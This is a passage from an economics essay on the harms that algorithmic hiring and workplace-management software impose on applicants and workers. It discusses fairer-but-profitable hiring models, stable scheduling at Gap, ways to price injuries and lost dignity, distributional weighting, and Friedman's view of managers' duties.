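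If competition is weak, shareholders keep the $6,000, and a large company has so many shareholders that each barely notices the gain. They also tend to be richer than pickers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that leading firms expect better returns from technology that automates expertise than from technology that makes workers more valuable, so the market is unlikely to correct this by itself.

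Injuries concentrate the loss even further. Suppose a faster pace causes one more injury a year among 100 pickers, and the injury costs the worker $25,000 after insurance. The average loss is $250 a picker, so a raise of about 13 cents an hour would fully compensate them for the added risk. But at the end of the year, 99 pickers are $250 better off and the injured one is $24,750 worse off. Only better insurance would cover that picker's loss.

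The same worker can also bear several losses. Eurofound found that people in already strained jobs reported more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family when software monitored their performance, and the increase was slightly larger than job strain and monitoring would explain separately. If the injured picker spends seven months recovering and then applies for an office job, a filter for six-month employment gaps may reject him before anyone reads why he was away.

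## Can the harm be reduced without reducing profit?

A firm has little reason to prevent losses that fall on applicants or warehouse pickers unless doing so would also raise profit. Some of the hiring systems an insurer might use would be both less profitable and less fair than another available system. Economists call the remaining systems the Pareto frontier. A firm using one of these can become fairer only by giving up profit, while a firm using any other system can increase both fairness and profit. Nobody knows the whole frontier, but finding one system that is both fairer and more profitable than the current one is enough to show that the firm is not on it.

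### Who gets an interview at a Fortune 500 firm

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, looked for such a system using 88,666 applications to a large US company between 2016 and 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and nine in ten interviews led to no hire. Interviews take skilled staff away from other work, so Li and colleagues treated a method as better for the firm if more of the people it selected for interviews were hired. They trained two models on interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each model then selected as many applicants from 2018 and early 2019 as the recruiters had.

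The ordinary model uses education, work history and similar facts to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, then selects the people with the highest chances. It learns only about the kinds of people it selects. If the firm has interviewed few people with a certain background, the model has little evidence about them and may rarely select them, so the firm gets little new evidence about them.

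The exploring model starts with the same estimate but adds a bonus for applicants whose estimates are uncertain. The bonus is larger the more an applicant differs from the people in the model's data. Suppose the model gives Ann a 20% chance of being hired, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and Ben a 15% chance, with an uncertainty of 6 points. The ordinary model picks Ann. The exploring model adds 1.96 times the uncertainty to each estimate, which gives the top of a 95% confidence range. Ann scores 23.9 and Ben scores 26.8, so Ben gets the interview. If people like Ben do badly, their estimate falls, the uncertainty shrinks and the model stops choosing them. If they do well, the firm has found good workers it used to overlook.

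| Who chose the interviewees | Hires per 100 interviews | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10 | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32 | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27 | 24.3% |
| Exploring model without data on race, ethnicity or sex | Slightly under 27 | 14% |
| Ordinary model with a quota for each group | About 10 | 19% |

For every 100 interviews, the exploring model leads to 17 more hires than the recruiters do and interviews about 15 more Black and Hispanic candidates. The recruiters could therefore have done substantially better on both measures at once. Someone who compared them only with the ordinary model would have missed this, and might have concluded that they were giving up good hires for diversity.

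Per 100 interviews, the exploring model produces five fewer hires than the ordinary model but selects 20 more Black and Hispanic interviewees. The firm can make up the five hires by holding more interviews. It needs 3.1 interviews per hire with the ordinary model, 3.7 with the exploring model and ten with the recruiters. If an interview takes $500 of staff time, the exploring model costs about $290 more per hire than the ordinary model and about $3,150 less than the recruiters. The firm could also use the exploring model for one opening in four and the ordinary model for the rest. About 9% of interviewees would then be Black or Hispanic, the same share as with the recruiters, and the firm would make roughly 31 hires per 100 interviews instead of the recruiters' ten.

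The main version of the exploring model uses race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, so a US employer that used it would risk a claim of disparate treatment. The version without these inputs is more realistic, and it still beats the recruiters on both counts. Of the applicants it selects, 14% are Black or Hispanic, close to their 13% share of all applicants.

The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees is also an incomplete measure of fairness. Asian applicants made up 58% of the pool but only 43% of the exploring model's interviewees. Their selection rate was about 0.37 times the rate for Hispanic applicants, far below the 0.8 threshold. In the version without data on race, the Asian share of interviewees rose to 63%, and the white share fell to 23%, from 34% under the recruiters.

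The quota result is weak evidence against quotas in general. Li and colleagues required the interviewees from each batch of 100 applicants to mirror the pool, which meant about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch, however strong the batch was. They blame this rigidity for the poor result. But the quota gave Black and Hispanic candidates only 14 more places per 100 than the ordinary model did. That change could reduce hires by at most 14, and the estimate fell by 22. The rest of the drop must come from also setting the number of places for other groups, or from noise in the estimates.

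### How far to trust the estimates

All the figures for the models are estimates from past data, because the firm never used either model. Li and colleagues knew the race and sex of everyone the models would have picked, but not whether the firm would have hired them, since it never interviewed most of them. They estimated this from the people the firm had interviewed, giving more weight to those who most resembled the models' picks.

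This method works only if recruiters had no useful information that the data lacked. Li and colleagues could test that assumption because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters passed many more people than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the applicants passed by the strictest recruiters should have been more likely to get the job, but they were not.

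Other checks also favor the exploring model, but by different amounts. Among people the firm interviewed, Li and colleagues compared those whom only the exploring model ranked in the top quarter with those whom only a model imitating the recruiters ranked there. The firm hired 20% of the first group and 6% of the second. The gain was much smaller for borderline applicants, who got an interview only if they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with above-average scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with lower scores, a difference that could be chance. A model's top picks should do better than its borderline ones, but a firm that used the model might still see fewer than 27 hires per 100 interviews.

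Li and colleagues had job performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among them, those whom recruiters were most likely to favour were less likely to get a top rating, so there is no sign that recruiters were accepting fewer hires in exchange for better workers. The gains could shrink if many firms used exploring models, because those firms would compete for the same overlooked candidates.

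### Equally accurate models that choose different people

An employer may be able to reduce adverse impact without a new type of model. Most prediction problems have many possible models with about the same accuracy, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that models with the same number of errors can make those errors about different people.

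Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group could do the job. Two models each make 40 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants wrongly rejected | 5 from A, 15 from B | 10 from A, 10 from B |
| Weak applicants wrongly passed | 15 from A, 5 from B | 10 from A, 10 from B |
| Total passed | 60 from A, 40 from B | 50 from A, 50 from B |
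| Impact ratio for group B | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Both models pass 100 people, 80 of whom can do the job, so the employer has no business reason to prefer Model 1. It may well end up with Model 1 anyway, because developers usually compare models on accuracy alone. A search for a less discriminatory alternative adds a second comparison:

1. The firm decides how accurate a model must be to serve its purpose.
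2. Its developers train many versions, changing things such as the random starting point, the facts included about each applicant and the way they fill in missing data.
3. They measure each version's accuracy and each group's selection rate on applicants whose data they did not use in training.
4. They discard the versions that are not accurate enough and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

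Developers already compare many models to find the most accurate one, so comparing selection rates as well adds little cost. Black and colleagues point to Upstart, a US lending company whose independent monitor found models with less disparate impact that performed about as well, even though it did not try every kind of change. Black and colleagues also want the law to require searches for such models.

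*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a firm should stop searching for a fairer model when the expected benefit of training one more is less than the cost. This answers sceptics who object that the search could go on for ever, since the next model might always be fairer. If a model costs $50 to train, and the firm values closing the gap in selection rates by one percentage point at $5,000, it should stop once the next model is expected to close the gap by less than 0.01 points. The firm cannot know the expected reduction in advance, but the paper's method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on it that is very likely to hold. The firm could then show this limit to a court.

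In their tests, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. This considerably weakens the objection about endless searches. However, the tests used credit and housing data rather than hiring data, and the rule only covers retraining by one fixed recipe. A firm cannot use it to estimate the gain from changing the recipe, for example by dropping a timed game from an assessment.

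The method also does little when a model makes few errors, because there are few to redistribute. Suppose 60 people in group A and 40 in group B can do the job. A perfectly accurate model would have an impact ratio of 0.67. The firm would then be on the frontier, and could improve the ratio only by making the model less accurate or by training and recruiting more people from group B.

A fairer model also doesn't remove the arbitrariness that individuals face. In the example, at least ten people from group A who pass under Model 1 fail under Model 2. Even two models with the same performance and group fairness, like those in a hiring case that *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes, can disagree about individual candidates, as the two models did about Alice and Juan.

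### Scheduling software and steadier hours

Scheduling shows a similar pattern in worker management. Retailers use software to forecast demand and match staff hours to it, which reduces paid idle time but can make workers' shifts change from day to day and week to week. In a 2016 national survey, 80% of US hourly workers said their hours varied from week to week, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. For someone who usually works 20 hours at $15 an hour, that is nearly eight hours, or $114. Two-fifths knew their schedule a week or less in advance, including 28% who knew it three days or less in advance.

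Such schedules make it hard to arrange childcare, attend classes or hold a second job. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports that women of colour are disproportionately likely to work under them. The surveys do not show how much of this instability comes from scheduling software, because managers changed rotas long before they had it. Soon's *Does better scheduling actually pay?* (2026), a review by a scheduling company, notes that the surveys linking unpredictable schedules to worse outcomes for workers cannot show that the schedules caused them.

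The best evidence on whether steadier schedules cost the employer money comes from the clothing chain Gap. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe an experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Gap had just told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. The experiment measured the effect of five further practices, which 19 of the stores adopted:

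- an app that let workers swap shifts without asking a manager
- more regular start and end times for shifts
- more consistent days and times for each worker from week to week
- an informal promise of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff at times when sales data suggested that a store was short of them

Gap's software kept producing schedules as before. It filled the hours in each store's budget with workers who had said they were available, but it did not account for their skills and made it hard to reuse the previous week's schedule. Managers in the 19 stores overrode some or all of its schedules more than half the time.

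*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the research team's later journal article, reports that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. The better-known 7% figure, from the 2018 report, is for median sales. The 3.3% is the safer guide because it is based on every store in its assigned group, however well the managers carried out the practices.

Williams and colleagues estimated that the 19 stores took in an extra $2.9 million over 35 weeks, while the extra staff cost about $31,200. Scaling their estimate down to a 3.3% rise in sales gives roughly $1.4 million. If a third of that was left after paying for the clothes, the gain was about $450,000, more than 14 times the cost of the extra staff. Managers' time would reduce that gain somewhat, and they warn that a national rollout might require new scheduling software.

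The experiment has weaknesses. Three of the 19 stores that adopted the practices had been in a pilot and were not randomly assigned, and only nine stores served as a comparison. Thirteen of the 19 also received extra staff hours, which could have raised sales even without more stable schedules. Because stores adopted the practices as a package, it is unclear which ones worked.

The change in workers' lives was also modest. Managers or workers changed the timing of 41% of shifts by at least 15 minutes after the schedule came out, compared with 46% without the new practices. In stores with the new practices, 75% of workers said they had a say in which days they worked, compared with 66% in the other stores. But the average worker got about an hour less a week under the new schedules (16.6 hours against 17.7), a loss of about $16 at $15 an hour, and about half of part-timers in both groups wanted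 more hours. The 77 people in the core group did better, and their average week rose from 21 hours to 26. Some of the firm's gain may have come from paying for fewer hours, so the experiment is better evidence that steadier schedules are good for profit than that they benefit every worker.

Customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which sent wrong information about deliveries, changed promotions at the last minute and scheduled visits by senior executives. Better scheduling software would therefore remove only part of the instability.

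### Asking workers before installing the software

Consulting workers could be another cheap way to improve a system, since they know which targets are unrealistic and which rules waste time. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this for the OECD with workers, managers and representatives of works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's employees) from three German manufacturing firms. The participants tried a simulated algorithmic management system and discussed design changes that affected both productivity and job quality. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

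The result shows such an agreement is possible, but the participants judged the gains themselves, and no factory has used the agreed design. German firms are also used to negotiating with works councils, which most US firms do not have. Earlier OECD surveys found that workers whose employers consulted or trained them about AI reported better outcomes, but considerate employers may consult more and also treat workers better in other ways. Milanez calls for larger studies in more industries and countries.

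### Why firms leave free improvements unused

If improvements like these are free, it is odd that firms have not already made them. Gap had better evidence than almost any other retailer, but when the study ended it cut advance notice of schedules from two weeks to ten days. In 2018, HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. Li and colleagues found no sign that any firm was using an exploring model to hire.

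One explanation is that firms can see the costs of an improvement more easily than its benefits. A retailer knows its wage bill every week, but it cannot see when a customer leaves because nobody was free to find her size. At Gap, a store that went over its budget for hours appeared in red in an email to the whole district. No email reported sales lost to a badly planned rota, so managers had good reason to cut hours even when this reduced profit.

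The problem is worse in hiring, because a firm sees only how the people it hired perform. A model that sometimes recommends applicants it is less certain about would supply some of the missing evidence. But the firm has to hold the extra interviews before it learns anything, and the recruiting department that pays for them may get no credit for the better hires.

Changes that do not reduce a firm's profit can still burden the people who would have to make them. Steadier hours at Gap would have required the marketing department to stop changing promotions late. Legal risk may also discourage firms, because measuring selection rates creates records that a rejected applicant could use in court. However, ignoring a difference in selection rates between groups does not make it lawful.

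Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that many of these improvements have costs that firms know about but researchers do not measure, such as retraining thousands of managers or replacing software that also runs payroll. The trials also took place where success was most likely, since Gap's store managers had volunteered. These are good reasons not to assume that a 5% gain in 19 stores would carry over to a whole chain. They are less convincing as a general defence of firms, which do not always check whether their practices are profitable. The German bakery chain had kept two checklists that lost it money, and Amazon turned down several proposals to ease the pace of work before testing them.

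### Where no free improvement exists

Some harms are the source of the profit, so the firm cannot remove them without losing it. If software lets a ride-hailing company pay a driver £8 for a trip instead of £10, giving back the £2 costs the company £2, unless the higher pay keeps enough drivers from leaving. The same applies to unpaid waiting time and automatic deductions for breaks that workers could not take.

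Firms can reduce only some of the harm from a fast pace without losing profit. Planning shorter walks between shelves can help both the warehouse and the picker, and so can rotating tasks if it prevents injuries without slowing anyone down. Once a firm has made these changes, slowing the pace means picking fewer items. In the earlier example, a faster walking pace could earn the warehouse $3 an hour while costing the picker the equivalent of $5, so a firm that makes only the improvements that pay for themselves will keep the faster pace.

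## How can the harm be measured and set beside profit?

In the warehouse example, the firm gains $3 an hour when a picker walks faster, but the picker would have wanted another $5 an hour to do it. The firm's gain appears in its accounts, while nobody records the picker's loss. Economists have several ways to estimate such a loss, and their estimates for the same injury can differ by a factor of two or three.

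### Counts and bills

The simplest measure is a count of injuries or rejections above some baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that illness cases in US nursing and residential care facilities fell by 60% in 2025, mostly because respiratory cases fell from 21,200 to 5,100. A care home that installed scheduling software that year could easily have mistakenly credited the software for a drop in its own cases.

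Counts also give equal weight to cases that differ in seriousness. In 2019 about three in 100 US workers had a recordable injury, but fewer than one in 100 missed a day of work because of it. In the pymetrics study, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations at equal rates, but not every recommendation leads to a job. If three in 100 recommended applicants were eventually hired, which is a guess, the extra recommendations would have led to about 345 jobs.

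Adding up lost earnings and bills turns the count into dollars. The National Safety Council's *Work Injury Costs* puts the cost to society of a work injury that needed medical attention at $48,000 in 2024. This covers lost wages, medical and administrative expenses, and employers' own costs, but does not show how much the injured worker bears.

The figure also leaves out pain and the things an injured person can no longer do at home. The National Safety Council's *Societal Costs* estimates that lost quality of life made up $6.1 trillion of the $7.4 trillion that all accidental injuries cost the United States in 2024. That total includes deaths and car crashes, so lost quality of life is probably a smaller share of the cost of a strained shoulder. Measuring harm by lost earnings also gives the same injury a higher value when the worker is paid more. A picker earning $40,000 a year loses $20,000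 in six months off work, while a manager earning $120,000 loses $60,000.

### What workers would give up

Willingness to pay, the wage a worker would give up to avoid a bad condition, can cover anything the worker cares about. Mas and Pallais measured it in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017) while recruiting for a real US call centre in 2016. They asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between two versions of a job. One was usually a standard 40-hour week, Monday to Friday, nine to five, and the other had different hours or a different location. Mas and Pallais randomly set the pay gap at up to $5 an hour and told applicants that their choice would not affect who was hired.

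In the version most like a job run by scheduling software, the employer set each week's hours a week in advance and could include evenings and weekends. On average, applicants would give up $3.41 an hour, or 20% of their pay, to avoid this schedule. That is about $6,800 over 2,000 hours. A quarter of applicants would give up less than $1.63 an hour, and another quarter would give up more than $5.20.

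The applicants objected to the hours themselves and seemed not to mind the short notice. They would give up just as much ($3.42) to avoid irregular hours that stayed the same every week, and $3.27 to avoid a fixed schedule that included weekends. A law requiring more notice might therefore do little for people like them. But Mas and Pallais guaranteed 40 hours a week in these jobs. A shop worker whose hours rise and fall also has an unpredictable income, and the experiment did not measure how much pay workers would give up to avoid that.

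The experiment also shows how easily such a measure can go wrong. Just over a quarter of the applicants were not paying attention, judging by how many chose a clearly worse job. Mas and Pallais's correction for this changed the estimates for people with strong preferences but barely changed the average. When they gave a nationally representative panel a similar choice, people would give up 29% of their pay to avoid employer-set schedules, while the applicants would give up 20%.

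Multiplying the average value people place on avoiding weekend work by the size of a workforce can overstate the harm, because people who don't mind weekends are more likely to take weekend jobs. The average can also hide the workers who mind most and have no other offer. A worker who assumes that a pleasant job also pays well may give a misleading answer about how much the pleasantness is worth. Andresen, Bhuller and Løvgren (2026) studied this problem by combining hypothetical job choices with workers' guesses about starting salaries in real jobs, and telling some of the workers what the jobs paid.

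### The value of avoiding an injury

Researchers can also infer the value of avoiding an injury from wages, as they do for the value of a statistical life. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* uses a value of $98,000, in 2019 dollars, for an injury that causes at least one missed day of work. An earlier review of US studies gave a range of $20,000 to $70,000 in 2000 dollars, or roughly $36,000 to $127,000 in 2024 dollars.

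In principle, this value includes pain as well as lost wages, because workers consider both when they choose a job. It leaves out some of the bills that insurance pays, since better-insured workers ask for less extra pay. The method also assumes that employers pay more for dangerous work, which *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* disputes. If employers can avoid fully compensating workers for a risk, the estimate is too low.

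Health economists measure harm in healthy years lost rather than wages, so the same loss of health counts equally for a picker and a director. They score a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction of that. A strained shoulder that lowers someone's score from 1 to 0.9 for six months takes away 0.05 of a healthy year, and a bad back that lowers it by the same amount for 30 years takes away three healthy years.

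To compare healthy years with profit, someone still has to put a dollar value on them. One crude way is to divide the $11 million that the same paper uses for the value of a statistical life by 40 remaining years, which gives $275,000 a year. At that rate, the shoulder case costs about $14,000 and the back case $825,000. This measure leaves out lost pay, and it counts lost autonomy or privacy only if the loss makes someone ill.

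### The price of a wrongful rejection

No published study appears to have priced a wrongful rejection by hiring software, but the calculation is simple:

price = chance of being hired × (cost of the extra wait for a job + pay lost in the next job)

A filter rejects the claims clerk over a gap in her work history. The numbers in this example are invented except where noted. She sends out five applications a week, each with a 3% chance of success, so she finds a job in 6.7 weeks on average. The 3% is close to the rate at which Mas and Pallais made offers, about 150 for some 5,400 completed applications. The insurer's job pays $16 an hour and would have lasted two years, and the next one she finds pays $15.

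An hour without work costs the clerk less than $16, because she can use the time for something else. Mas and Pallais estimated the value of that time by offering applicants 20 or 40 hours a week. The average applicant would accept $10 an hour for 40 hours instead of $16 an hour for 20, which is $400 a week instead of $320. The average applicant was therefore willing to work the extra 20 hours for $80, or $4 an hour. On that basis, each hour the clerk waits for a job costs her $16 minus $4, or $12.

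If the insurer would have hired her, the rejection costs her about $3,200 in waiting (267 hours at $12 an hour) and $4,000 in lower pay over 4,000 hours, or $7,200 in total. The chance of that is 3%, so the average loss is $216. Three in every 100 people in her position lose $7,200 and the rest lose nothing, and none of them knows which group she is in.

A recruiter paid $30 an hour who spends five minutes on an application costs the insurer $2.50. If more than about one in 86 rejections were wrong, the filter would cost the people it rejects more than it saves the insurer. However, the $216 is only a wrongly rejected applicant's loss, and society loses less because someone else gets the job.

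If many employers share a filter that blocks half of her applications, her search takes twice as long. The extra 6.7 weeks cost her about $3,200, or 15 times as much as a single rejection. The longer gap in her work history may also trigger the same filter again.

An employer knows two of the numbers in the formula, the wage and the share of applicants it hires. The $4 value of the applicant's time is a rough estimate, with a standard error of $2.61. Researchers could find the length of the wait and the pay in the next job from tax or payroll records. They could also use LinkedIn, as Avery and colleagues did for the Monash applicants, but it rarely shows pay. The number of wrong rejections is the hardest to find, but a firm could learn something about it by interviewing a random sample of the people it rejects.

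### A faster pace, in dollars

In an invented example, a firm with 10,000 workers speeds up their work and gains $15 million a year in profit. Injuries rise from 4 to 5.5 per 100 workers, which is 150 more a year. Each one costs the injured worker $80,000 after insurance, so the workers lose $12 million. In dollars, the profit exceeds the harm by $3 million. The harm is greater if a dollar a worker loses counts for more than 1.25 times (15 divided by 12) as much as a dollar a shareholder gains.

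The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how much a worker's dollar would have to count for the harm to equal the $15 million gain. A number below 1 means the harm is already larger than the gain in plain dollars.

| Assumption | Extra injuries | Cost per injury | Total harm | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 150 | $80,000 | $12.0 million | 1.25 |
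| National Safety Council's cost | 150 | $48,000 | $7.2 million | 2.08 |
| Value inferred from wages, 2019 dollars | 150 | $98,000 | $14.7 million | 1.02 |
| The same value in 2024 prices | 150 | About $120,000 | $18.0 million | 0.83 |
| Injuries would have fallen to 3.5 per 100 anyway | 200 | $80,000 | $16.0 million | 0.94 |
| Injuries would have risen to 4.5 per 100 anyway | 100 | $80,000 | $8.0 million | 1.88 |

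Adjusting one published figure for inflation is enough to reverse the result. The lower published figure leaves out pain, and the higher one covers only injuries that led to a missed day of work, so neither fits the example exactly. If most of the 150 extra injuries were minor, even $80,000 each would be too high. The number of extra injuries is also uncertain. In a workforce this size, chance alone could easily change the difference between two years by 60 injuries either way, or $4.8 million.

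The firm already pays part of the cost of injuries, and that part can be counted twice. Insurance Journal (2025) reports the insurer Liberty Mutual's estimate that injuries causing more than five days off work cost US employers $58.8 billion a year in medical and lost-wage payments. That is about a third of the National Safety Council's total for all work injuries, $181.4 billion, though the two cover different cases. Suppose the firm pays a quarter of the $48,000 for each injury, or $1.8 million for 150 injuries. If the $15 million is its gain after those payments, the harm to everyone else is $5.4 million, and using the full $7.2 million would charge the firm twice. If the $15 million is its gain before those payments, its gain after them is $13.2 million.

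A firm that compares the full speed-up only with the old pace can also miss a better choice. Suppose a milder speed-up would earn $11 million and raise injuries only to 4.5 per 100, costing workers $4 million. Its gain would exceed the harm by $7 million, compared with $3 million for the full speed-up. Going from the milder pace to the full speed-up would earn the firm another $4 million but cost workers another $8 million.

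The harm figure in the example also covers only injuries, although all 10,000 workers have to work faster. Each works about 2,000 hours a year, so the $3 million surplus comes to 15 cents per hour worked. If the workers would want more than 15 cents an hour to put up with the extra effort, apart from the risk of injury, the harm exceeds the profit even without any weighting. Customers, however, may gain from lower prices, and that gain does not show up in the firm's profit.

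### How much more a worker's dollar counts

A distributional weight is a number that makes a dollar lost by one person count for more or less than a dollar gained by another. The usual reason for weighting is that an extra dollar matters less to people who have more money. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that the weights put people on an equal footing, because a weighted dollar represents the same amount of well-being at any income.

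Economists often calculate the weight as

weight = (median income / person's income)^ε

where ε is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. They estimate ε from evidence such as how people save or how much they will pay to avoid a financial risk. The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis set it at 1.4. With a median household income of $75,000, a household on $40,000 gets a weight of 2.4 and one on $200,000 gets 0.25.

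In the pace example, only the ratio between the workers' weight and the shareholders' weight matters. If the workers' households live on $40,000 a year, their dollar counts for this many times a shareholder's dollar:

| Shareholder's household income | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| $100,000 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 3.61 |
| $200,000 | 2.63 | 5.00 | 9.52 |

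Almost any plausible ε therefore gives a weight above the break-even value of 1.25, making the harm greater than the profit, unless the shareholders are barely richer than the workers. The result depends mostly on who owns the firm and how well off they are. It could be very different for a firm owned by a pension fund for retired teachers than for one owned by a founder with a billion dollars.

Many economists reject these weights. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the 2023 version of the guidance. Kenkel, who had objected that it departed from standard practice, notes that a later executive order rescinded it and restored the 2003 version. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) raises practical difficulties with modelling and data, and it is hard to find out who gains when a firm's profit rises.

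The main objection in principle is that weighting is a wasteful way to help poorer people. In the pace example, the best outcome in dollars is for the firm to speed up and pay the workers $13 million, which leaves the workers $1 million better off and the firm $2 million. If weights lead a regulator to forbid the speed-up, both gains are lost. But the objection is strong only if someone actually makes the payment.

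### Poorer workers, adaptation and misjudged risks

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so two people who dislike an injury equally can put different prices on it. Most US estimates suggest that the value people place on avoiding a risk of death falls by 5% to 7% when income falls by 10%. If injuries follow the same pattern, an injury that workers on $60,000 value at $98,000 would be worth about $77,000 to a picker on $40,000. A firm that used these figures would find it cheapest to put the dangerous work where people earn least.

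One remedy is to use the same value for everyone, as US safety regulators do for deaths and injuries. This already gives the picker's dollar a weight of about 1.3 in the example, so adding a full distributional weight would partly count his poverty twice. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New federal heat standard offers novel distributional analysis* makes this point about a proposed rule to protect workers from heat. It argues against weighting the rule's official benefits, which all come from avoided deaths and injuries, but says it would have been good for the agency to experiment with weights for other benefits, such as job satisfaction.

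A second objection is that people get used to bad conditions and stop complaining, so their answers would understate the harm. Minecraft players put up with lower ratings from an AI manager, which shows that a lack of complaints proves little. But workers in the national panel had apparently not got used to changing schedules. Those whose employers already gave them such schedules would give up 27% of their pay to avoid one, against 30% for everyone else, a difference that could be chance. The figures were close even though people who mind such hours less are probably more likely to take these jobs.

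Workers may also misjudge risks. Defenders of wage-based values reply that workers' beliefs about danger generally track the official records, and in one study of chemical workers the average belief matched the industry's actual injury rate. That is good evidence for long-standing, visible hazards, but it is less convincing for a change in pace. In a team of 20, a rise from 4 to 5.5 injuries per 100 workers a year means a rise from 0.8 injuries a year to 1.1, which nobody on the team could notice. New information can also change what workers want, as Cullen and colleagues found when they told people that employers can train AI on monitoring data.

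### Do dignity, privacy and equal treatment have a price?

*Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market* (Dube, Naidu and Reich, 2022) estimates the monetary value workers place on dignity at work. The researchers recruited Walmart workers through Facebook advertisements and asked whether they could express themselves at work, rely on their co-workers, and expect respect and fairness from their supervisors. They then offered the workers hypothetical jobs with different pay and conditions. Workers valued an improvement of one standard deviation in dignity (roughly from average to the best sixth) at 6% to 8% of their wages.

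If the faster pace took that much dignity from 10,000 workers on $40,000 a year, the loss would be $24 million to $32 million, about twice the firm's gain. Lewis found extensive digital surveillance as unwelcome as a 16% pay cut, compared with a basic weekly check on productivity, which would mean a loss of $64 million for these workers. Both figures come from hypothetical choices, and most of the nearly 85,000 people the job centre emailed to recruit Lewis's respondents did not take part. But even if the true value of dignity were a quarter of the lower figure, the loss would use up the $3 million surplus.

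Some critics object to putting a price on harm at all. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot decide whether employers should protect workers from heat, because lives and suffering have no real price. There is a good reason to resist pricing equal treatment in particular. If a Black applicant would accept $200 to let a firm lower her score because of her race, paying her would not make the treatment equal, and she might accept so little because of years of such treatment.

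The usual reply is that a harm without a price often gets counted as zero. BlueGreen Alliance's *Economic Benefits of Workplace Heat Safeguards* (2025) gives the official estimates for the heat rule, which would cost businesses about $7.8 billion a year and prevent deaths and illnesses worth nearly $9.2 billion. Without a price on those deaths and illnesses, the rule would appear to cost $7.8 billion and bring no benefit. Public Citizen itself adds up the financial costs of failing to protect workers, which suggests that it sees some merit in this reply. Relying on prices is also risky, since lowering the value of the benefits by about 15% would make the rule fail a cost-benefit test.

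Refusing to put a price on a harm amounts to counting it as zero only in some cases. A firm that leaves dignity out of the calculation does count it as zero. But a firm can also treat something as a limit that no amount of profit justifies crossing, which gives it more weight than any price would. Equal treatment by race fits this second approach. Privacy rarely does, because a strict limit would forbid even a clock-in record, so somebody has to decide how much monitoring is too much.

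In such cases a firm can work backwards from the profit, without claiming to know what dignity is worth. In the pace example, the managers would only need to find out whether their workers would give up 15 cents an hour to keep the old pace, which they could probably learn from a confidential survey.

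## When, if ever, does profit justify the harm?

Even if a firm knew exactly how much its software harmed workers and applicants, it would still have to decide whether the profit justified the harm. Economists and philosophers disagree about this, and two cases show where they disagree.

The pace case is the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 workers. Faster work earns it $15 million a year and causes 150 extra injuries, which cost the injured workers $12 million after insurance. In the screening case, an insurer hires 100 claims clerks a year from two equally large groups of applicants. Its recruiters used to hire 50 from each group, and 60 of the 100 did the job well. With a new tool, the insurer hires 60 from group A and 40 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.67, and 75 do well. If a good clerk is worth $20,000 a year more to the insurer than a poor one, the tool earns it $300,000 a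 year. In both cases, the firm has already made every improvement that costs nothing.

### The manager's duty to the owners

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that managers work for a firm's owners and should usually make them as much money as possible, within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, a manager who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders if returns fall, from customers if prices rise, and from employees if wages fall. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he saw as a job for elected governments. He did not object to a sole owner doing the same, because that owner is spending his own money.

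Friedman thought it wrong for a manager to reduce poverty by hiring the "hard core" unemployed instead of better-qualified people. This example is close to the screening case. On his view, the insurer should use the tool and the warehouse should speed up, unless law or custom forbids it or the harm would cost the firm more in the long run.

Critics can turn the tax argument around, since the manager who speeds up the warehouse moves $12 million of costs onto workers, who did not elect him either. Friedman would answer that nobody has to take part in a free market, so a worker who stays must expect to be better off than if he left. His defence then depends on consent and on his own condition that firms compete "without deception or fraud", which a warehouse breaks if it misleads applicants about its targets. "Ethical custom" could rule out much more, but Friedman never explained what it includes,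 and the shorter version of his rule at the end of the essay omits it.

### Gains that could pay for the losses

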